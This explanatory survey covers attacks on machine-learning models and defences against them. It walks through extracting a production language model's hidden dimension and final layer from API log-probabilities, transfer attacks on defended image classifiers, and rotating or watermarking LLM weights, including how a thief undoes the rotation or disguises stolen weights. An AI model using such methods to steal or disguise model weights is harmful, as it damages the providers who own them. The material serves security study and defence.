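If a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden dimension of two, each answer is a list of three scores, or a point in three-dimensional space. The scores come from only two numbers, so all the points lie on one plane. Someone who collects enough answers can find this plane and infer that the hidden dimension is two. In LLaMA 7B, each point has 32,000 coordinates, but all the points lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace. After about 4,096 varied answers, every further answer is a weighted sum of earlier ones.

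The position of the sheet also partly reveals W. The attacker recovers W × G, where G is an unknown h × h table of numbers. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for models of this type, answers alone can't determine W exactly, because different versions of W can produce identical answers if the earlier layers change to match.

No provider they knew of returned the full list of scores. But the APIs of OpenAI and Google showed the probabilities of the likeliest tokens and also let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers combined these two features to work out the other scores. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models:

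| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the last two, but other people had found the same weakness. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries.

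The layer would be only a small part of a model: about 131 million parameters (32,000 × 4,096) in LLaMA 7B, or 2% of the total, and 0.4% of the total in the 65-billion-parameter version. The attack relies on the last step being a plain multiplication, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to the earlier layers, which are nonlinear. They also write that learning this layer appears to have no immediate practical consequences. The attack shows that some of a hidden model's parameters can be extracted, but not that extracting them helps anyone fool the model.

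### What the providers changed

The researchers told the affected providers in December 2023 and gave them 90 days. Their blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), reports that Google then changed its API, and that OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that use the two features together. The attack is still possible with one feature, but Carlini and colleagues found that it costs about ten times as much. At that ratio, extracting the full layer of a gpt-3.5 model would now cost roughly $20,000 to $80,000. Anthropic's API had never offered the feature for adjusting tokens, so the attack didn't work there.

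A provider can close a gap in an API within weeks if somebody reports it, which NXP could not do with its smart cards.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest a decoy, in which the provider adds extra columns to W and fills the matching hidden values with random noise too small to affect the answers noticeably. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768. This defence relies purely on obscurity. It takes little effort and would mislead anyone who runs the published attack, but an attacker who suspects a decoy would no longer trust the measured dimension.

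Limiting suspicious queries is difficult because an attacker can open several accounts. Carlini and colleagues point out that a provider would have to pool the queries of all its users to stop this, which creates privacy risks. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that providers have to look at traffic over time because each query in an extraction attack can look ordinary, and the evidence builds up only over many queries.

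APIs still reveal more than the text of an answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 model endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned token probabilities on request, most of them for the 20 most likely tokens. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues could tell from a single such answer which number format a model uses for its scores. They found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and the newer GPT-4o a 16-bit one. This is a minor detail, again far from a copy of the model, but OpenAI had not intended to reveal it.

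### Hiding whether a model has a defence

Besides keeping the parameters secret, a provider can decline to say whether it has defended its model against adversarial examples. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum measured how much this secrecy protects a model against transfer attacks.

They gathered 181 image classifiers, 92 of them undefended and 89 defended, mostly from public collections. They used 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. For each surrogate they ran nine published attacks, with changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 4 out of 255 on ImageNet. The table gives the share of pictures that the targets mislabelled. The attack results are averages over the nine attacks, from the conference version of the study:

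| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 25.3% | 20.4% | 31.3% | 32.3% |

Attackers did better when their surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended, even if the defences differed. On CIFAR-10, a defended surrogate added 8.1 percentage points to a defended target's error rate, while an undefended surrogate added 2.5. A defended surrogate worked poorly against an undefended target.

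The difference was larger for the better attacks. VNI-FGSM, which follows the gradient while smoothing out its variations, added 3.4 points against defended CIFAR-10 models when the surrogate was undefended and 17.2 when it was defended. Earlier tests of such attacks used only undefended surrogates, so they made defended models look safer than they are.

An attacker who wrongly assumes that a model has no defence therefore loses a good deal. But a sensible attacker may correctly guess whether the model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues treated this as a game in which the provider chooses a defended or an undefended model and the attacker chooses a surrogate. They compared the results when both choose at the same time and when the provider announces its choice first.

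With VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, secrecy gained the provider nothing. Its best choice is always to defend the model, and an attacker can work that out. On ImageNet the error rates were closer together:

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the provider announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the provider instead uses the undefended model with probability q and hides which one it has picked, it can choose q so that both surrogates do equally well:

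58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, whichever surrogate the attacker chooses. Secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

Across all nine attacks and both image datasets, secrecy helped the provider in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet, or nine of the 5,000 test images. Fenaux and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "obscuring the defense status is a beneficial strategy for the defender". They see the small gain as a sign that more transparency, or a wider choice of defences, might matter more.

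The direction of the effect is believable, but the measured gain is too small to support much of a policy. Replacing the median surrogate used in the game with the most robust one changes VNI-FGSM's error rate on defended ImageNet models from 36.41% to 36.05%, a difference as large as the gain from secrecy. The game also leaves out an attacker who uses defended and undefended surrogates together to build one image, and the results cover only image classifiers.

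A provider could get even that gain without hiding its policy. In the game, a provider that discloses its choice must name one model and can't announce odds. But a provider could publish the odds and keep only each draw secret, as in the switching game, and the attacker would still be limited to 36.07%.

### What openness finds

Hall, Mundahl and Park, in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, use the history of computer security to argue for transparency. They concede that a designer who has already taken every sensible precaution may gain some protection by hiding the system, since attackers must then work out how it operates before they can look for flaws. They object to what happens over the following years.

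Keeping a design secret, as with the MIFARE card, prevents outsiders from reviewing it and other designers from learning from its flaws. Hall and colleagues give "anonymised" data as an example of learning from published flaws. Organisations used to publish records about individuals after removing the names, until researchers used data from AOL and Netflix to show that they could often identify the people anyway. That made organisations more careful, and researchers developed differential privacy, a method that adds randomness and puts a mathematical limit on what published results reveal about any one person.

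They also want designers to state which attacks a system does not protect against, so that customers can decide where to use it. For a model behind an API, the designers might say that a defence covers small changes to pictures but not printed patches. Although this statement helps attackers a little, it is much more useful to a bank deciding whether to rely on the model.

This argument and the argument for hiding a defence address different questions. Fenaux and colleagues ask how often a single attack succeeds when the models and attacks don't change, while Hall and colleagues ask who will find the flaws over several years and whether anyone will fix them. Secrecy can lower an attack's success rate today but leave the provider worse off later.

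Fenaux and colleagues could carry out their study of 181 classifiers only because other researchers had published their defended models. The study found that earlier tests had underestimated the best transfer attack on defended models by 12.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ImageNet. Both corrections are many times larger than the gain from hiding a defence.

The comparison with software has a weakness, however, because programmers can often fix a bug soon after someone reports it, but nobody knows how to fix a classifier so that adversarial examples stop working. After a decade of published attacks, the better attacks still made even defended ImageNet models mislabel more than a third of the pictures. If a provider can't fix a flaw, publishing it helps attackers immediately but helps customers only by warning them. The longer version of *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*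 reports Schneier's related caveat that open source code improves security only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly.

Other differences, according to Hall and colleagues, are that publishing a model's training data can expose private information and that publishing the measure a model optimises can make that measure easier to game. They do not ask for every detail to be public. A provider could keep the parameters private, give selected researchers access to the model, and agree with them on a delay before they publish. Carlini and colleagues carried out their attack in roughly this way, but many providers' terms of service still forbid or discourage such research.

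### When a robust model is worth its cost

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies can manage the risk of adversarial attacks without making their models robust. They define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and compare an ordinary model with a robust but less accurate one.

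Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of queries that are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that none fools the robust one, though the robust model still makes its usual mistakes on the attacked inputs. If all errors cost the same, the error rates are

ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p,
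robust model: 1 − A + z.

They are equal when z = A × p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of queries are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before counting the extra cost of training it.

Real defences lose more accuracy than that. In Fenaux and colleagues' study, undefended CIFAR-10 models were 94.0% accurate on average and defended ones 87.7%. With this loss of 6.3 points, a defended model would be worth using only if at least about 6.7% of all queries were attacks. But if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.7%. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on how much harm an attack does, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge can be orders of magnitude more than an ordinary error does.

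Raff and colleagues prefer to make attacks less likely by changing the system around the model. A provider can require a credit card for API access, check a random sample of the model's answers by hand, or add rules that don't depend on machine learning. In one of their cases, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past the face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. They suggest that the office could have registered people in person and issued them cryptographic keys, which are secrets in Kerckhoffs's sense. A face can't serve as such a secret because anyone can photograph it.

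Some of their other advice looks too optimistic. They recommend retraining a model every few months so that old attacks stop working, but most of the photographs that fooled one of Morphence's pools also fooled the next. They also cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, but the attacks in Fenaux and colleagues' study succeeded much more often against undefended CIFAR-10 models, probably because their surrogate models were trained on the same images as the targets.

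Raff and colleagues also doubt that anyone would steal a model through its API, since a thief could build a similar one with the same effort. In one case they discuss, researchers copied a translation system for a single pair of languages, while the real product covers more than 100 languages, or about 5,000 pairs. This is a good argument about thieves who want to sell a rival product, but an attacker who only wants a surrogate for preparing adversarial examples needs to copy only the part they intend to attack.

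They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models many other firms build into their products, because attackers have more to gain there. They also expect the risk to grow elsewhere, because as companies block easier attacks, fooling the model may become the easiest remaining attack.

### Which attackers a higher cost deters

An attacker who wants money will stop if the attack costs more than it earns. Suppose preparation costs F, each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and each success is worth g. After n attempts, the expected profit is

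n × (s × g − c) − F.

The following figures are invented for illustration. Before the provider adds a defence, preparation costs $500 and half of all attempts succeed. Afterwards, preparation costs $5,000 and a quarter of attempts succeed. Each attempt is free in both cases.

| Attacker | Attempts | Gain per success | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer avoiding one fee | 1 | $100 | −$450 | −$4,975 |
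| Small-time fraudster | 50 | $100 | $2,000 | −$3,750 |
| Fraud ring | 5,000 | $100 | $249,500 | $120,000 |
| Saboteur with one valuable target | 1 | $1,000,000 | $499,500 | $245,000 |

The customer had no reason to attack. The defence deters only the small-time fraudster. It halves the ring's profit, which helps the provider, but the ring will carry on because it spreads the cost of preparation over thousands of attempts.

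A charge on every attempt works better against the ring. If each attempt requires a newly verified account that costs $30, the ring spends $30 to earn $25 on average, so it loses money however often it tries. The saboteur would hardly notice the charge, so the provider needs a defence that makes success very unlikely, or a person who checks the most important decisions.

The attack on OpenAI's models would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which would deter a student but not a rival company. The rival would still have little reason to pay, because the layer is of no obvious use to it. If someone found a use for the layer, that price might no longer deter anyone with a large budget.

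Attackers can also share the cost of preparation. If the ring sells its finished attack for $500, the small-time fraudster can avoid spending $5,000 on preparation and expect a profit of $750 from 50 free attempts. This requires the attack to still succeed for the buyer, which it probably will if every customer uses the same model through the same API, at least until the provider notices.

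## Language model weights that are rotated against theft

A provider that offers a language model only through an API must still protect the model's parameters, or weights, from anyone who breaks into its servers. The weights fill a very large file, and copying it all at once would be easy to notice, so a careful thief might copy it in pieces over weeks. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines a moving target defence against this slow theft, which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023. At regular intervals, the server replaces the weights with different ones that give the same answers, so pieces copied at different times should not fit together.

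### Turning queries and keys together

Most language models are transformers, networks that use attention to set how much each token draws on the others. For each token, the model multiplies a list of numbers by each of two tables of weights, W_Q and W_K, to get two shorter lists, the token's *query* and its *key* (unrelated to a cryptographic key). To score how relevant token 1 is to token 2, the model multiplies the entries of token 2's query by the matching entries of token 1's key and adds up the products. If the rows of Q are the queries and the rows of K are the keys, the table of all the scores is QKᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns.

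A rotation R turns every list of numbers in the same way and keeps its length. Multiplying by Rᵀ turns it back, so RRᵀ changes nothing. If the server replaces W_Q with W_Q R and W_K with W_K R, the queries become QR, the keys become KR, and the scores stay the same:

(QR)(KR)ᵀ = Q R Rᵀ Kᵀ = QKᵀ.

For example, take two tokens with queries (5, 0) and (5, 10) and keys (10, 5) and (0, 5). Let R have the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a turn of about 53 degrees. It changes any pair (a, b) into (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b). The queries become (3, −4) and (11, 2), and the keys become (10, −5) and (4, 3). The first query and the first key used to score 5 × 10 + 0 × 5 = 50, and now they score 3 × 10 + (−4) × (−5), which is also 50. The other scores don't change either, unless someone mixes old and new weights:

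| | Query 1, key 1 | Query 1, key 2 | Query 2, key 1 | Query 2, key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old queries, old keys | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| New queries, new keys | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Old queries, new keys | 50 | 20 | 0 | 50 |

A thief who copied W_Q before the change and W_K after it would have the mismatched pair shown in the last row. The second token should attend most to the first, with a score of 100, but in the thief's copy that score is 0.

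A query made of two numbers can be rotated by only one angle. A transformer runs attention in several parallel units called heads, and in a head with 128 numbers per query, the rotation has 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 independent angles, too many for anyone to guess.

### Which parts of a transformer can change

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer has to add information about each token's position. Early models added it to the input, before the queries and keys were computed. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that adding it there does not limit how the server can change the queries and keys while keeping the model's output the same. The server can even stretch the queries if it shrinks the keys to match.

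Many recent models use rotary encoding instead, which restricts the choice of rotation much more. The model groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. If P is the turn for the distance between two tokens, their score is q P kᵀ. After the server's rotation R, the score becomes q R P Rᵀ kᵀ, which is the same only if the order of R and P doesn't matter. Two turns of the same pair can be applied in either order, so the example above would still work. A rotation that mixes numbers from different pairs generally changes the scores. The server can therefore choose only 64 angles for a head with 128 numbers, instead of 8,128.

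Many models also let several heads share one set of keys, so the server must rotate those heads together. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the numbers that the server can choose freely for the queries and keys of one layer, including stretching. A basic transformer with H heads of D numbers each leaves H × D² numbers free, while one with rotary encoding and G groups of heads leaves only G × D. For 32 heads of 128 numbers in 8 groups, the count drops from 524,288 to 1,024.

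Brown and colleagues leave position encodings out of their derivation, but the Qwen2.5 models in their experiments use rotary encoding. Applying an arbitrary rotation to the queries and keys, as in their formulas, would change these models' output.

The defence also rotates a third list of numbers that attention uses for each token, its *value*. The model adds up the values in proportions set by the scores and multiplies the result by an output table, W_O. The server can rotate the values and build the reverse rotation into W_O without changing the result, because (VR)(RᵀW_O) = VW_O. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), this works regardless of the details of position encoding.

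After attention, the numbers go through a feed-forward block, which applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. Bento and Seabra (2026) explain in *GaugeQuant* why this prevents general rotations. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves (5, 0) unchanged, but if the server first rotates (5, 0) to (3, −4), the function returns (3, 0), and reversing the rotation doesn't give (5, 0). The server can still reorder the block's units. In many models, it can also apply a single rotation to the numbers that pass from layer to layer, as *ARO* (2026) describes, but it must then change every table that reads or writes those numbers.

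All these changes take little computing time. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, applied several of them to LLaMA models, using only the rotations that rotary encoding allows. Without a graphics processor, changing the queries and keys took about 7 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters and 106 seconds for one with 70 billion. The answers were nearly the same, but computers store weights with limited precision, so rounding altered 0.18% of the predicted tokens, and 1.77% when the researchers combined three kinds of change. A server that repeatedly rotated its latest copy would accumulate such errors. The scheme that Brown and colleagues describe avoids this by starting from the original weights each time.

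### Why the thief can undo the rotation

Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about the defence can convert the weights to a standard form that is the same whatever rotation the server used. The attacker can then combine pieces stolen in different intervals.

The defence has this weakness because the model has to keep working. However often the server changes W_Q and W_K, the scores must stay the same, so anyone who can read both tables can calculate what the server calculates. In the example, the first two rows of scores are identical, so someone who has only the new queries and keys still knows all four of the original scores.

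A thief who steals rotated weights doesn't need to know the rotation, because every rotated version is a complete working model. The rotation is a good secret in other respects, since it passes both of the tests that Carlini and colleagues set. The server can draw a new one in seconds, and an attacker can learn practically nothing about it from the model's answers.

The thief in this threat model can read all the weights at any moment and is limited only by the speed of exfiltration. Rotating the weights would do more against someone who only ever saw fragments of them.

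The researchers restored one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. After a few tens of training steps, the layer was useful again and the model recovered its performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Restoring all the layers at once was much harder. The rotation may therefore add real work for someone who wants the whole model, but nobody has measured how much, and the difficulty may come from the method the researchers tried. They conclude that the defence is not sufficient alone.

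They also tried adding noise to the weights, which increased the error in the restored weights by nearly half but lowered the model's MMLU score by about 6%. They expect that a sophisticated attacker could filter the noise out. They suggest looking for transformations that provably cannot be reversed efficiently, which would give the defence something like the computational security of a good cipher. Nobody seems to have found one yet that also keeps the model fast and accurate.

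### Attacks on inputs work as before

Rotating the weights does not protect a model against adversarial examples. Apart from rounding, the rotated model computes the same function, so its answers and its gradient with respect to the input stay the same. An input that fools the model before a rotation will also fool it afterwards, and someone who stole an earlier copy can still use it to prepare attacks. Rotation also doesn't make it harder to copy the model's abilities through queries.

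The cars' retrained vision models stayed close to the factory model but stopped many attacks, whereas rotated weights may differ from the originals in almost every number and stop none. How much the parameters change is therefore a poor guide to how well a moving target defence protects a model. To resist attacks on inputs, variants must behave differently on those inputs, as variants of a program with different memory addresses do. Different weights are enough to make stolen pieces hard to combine, provided the thief can't work out how they differ.

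### Marking the weights instead

Brown and colleagues compared the rotation with two other defences. One was to fine-tune the model so that its weights are harder to compress, since a smaller file takes less time to steal. This made the weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress. The other was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the provider made that copy. They consider the watermark the most promising of the three defences because it is cheap and reasonably robust. It can help the provider recognise a stolen model, find out which server it came from, fix the vulnerability and go to court, but it does not prevent theft.

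Their mark contains 128 bits, which an error-correcting code expands so that a few wrong bits don't matter. For each bit of the expanded message, the provider takes R randomly chosen weights, gives each a random sign, +1 or −1, and shifts the weight by a tiny amount in that direction for a 1 or in the opposite direction for a 0. The size of the shift is

γ = 6σ / √R,

where σ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer. To read the bit, the provider multiplies each chosen weight by its sign and adds up the results. The shifts all push the sum the same way and contribute R × γ = 6σ√R. The original weights have nothing to do with the signs and mostly cancel out, leaving a random remainder of about σ√R. With a million weights, each shift is only 0.6% of σ, yet the bit stands out from that remainder by a factor of six. The method can be public, because only the positions and signs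 have to stay secret.

The researchers marked one layer of a model in 0.1 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens of new text. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong afterwards, and the decoder recovered the whole 128-bit message.

This is good evidence that the mark survives a little ordinary training, but Bento and Seabra call even their own run of about 4 million tokens short. Brown and colleagues did not test the mark against someone trying to remove it. They also do not report whether it survives heavy compression, although the thief they have in mind would compress the weights before taking them. *AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on recognising copied models, warns that marks in the weights may become less reliable after compression or strong fine-tuning.

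A thief can also use function-preserving changes to disguise a stolen model. *FNF* (2026) notes that reordering and rescaling the weights can hide the theft from anyone who compares weights directly. If the provider looks for its mark at fixed positions, reordering alone may hide it.

Fernandez and colleagues had used such changes as a watermark, by giving every customer a differently arranged copy of the same model. With 256 possible arrangements for each of 64 places in the network, a copy carries 64 bytes of identification. Fine-tuning left every byte readable in the one model they tested. But they warn that a customer who knows the method can rearrange the copy again "at no cost". The provider could still recognise the model as its own, but not tell who had leaked it. A provider that kept a record of its rotations would likewise have a timestamp for a stolen copy without extra work, but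 the thief would erase it by restoring the standard form.

The quantities that stay constant are just as useful to the owner. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tie their watermark to QKᵀ, which a thief can't change much without damaging the model. They report that the watermark survived reordering, rescaling, fine-tuning and attempts by several customers to combine their copies, though they ran these tests themselves.

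The owner needs the suspect's weights to read any of these watermarks. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) suggests getting them through a court order or a purchase on the grey market. That might work against a company that sells a stolen model, and the owner can check published weights immediately. A watermark is unlikely to expose a foreign intelligence service that runs the model only on its own computers.
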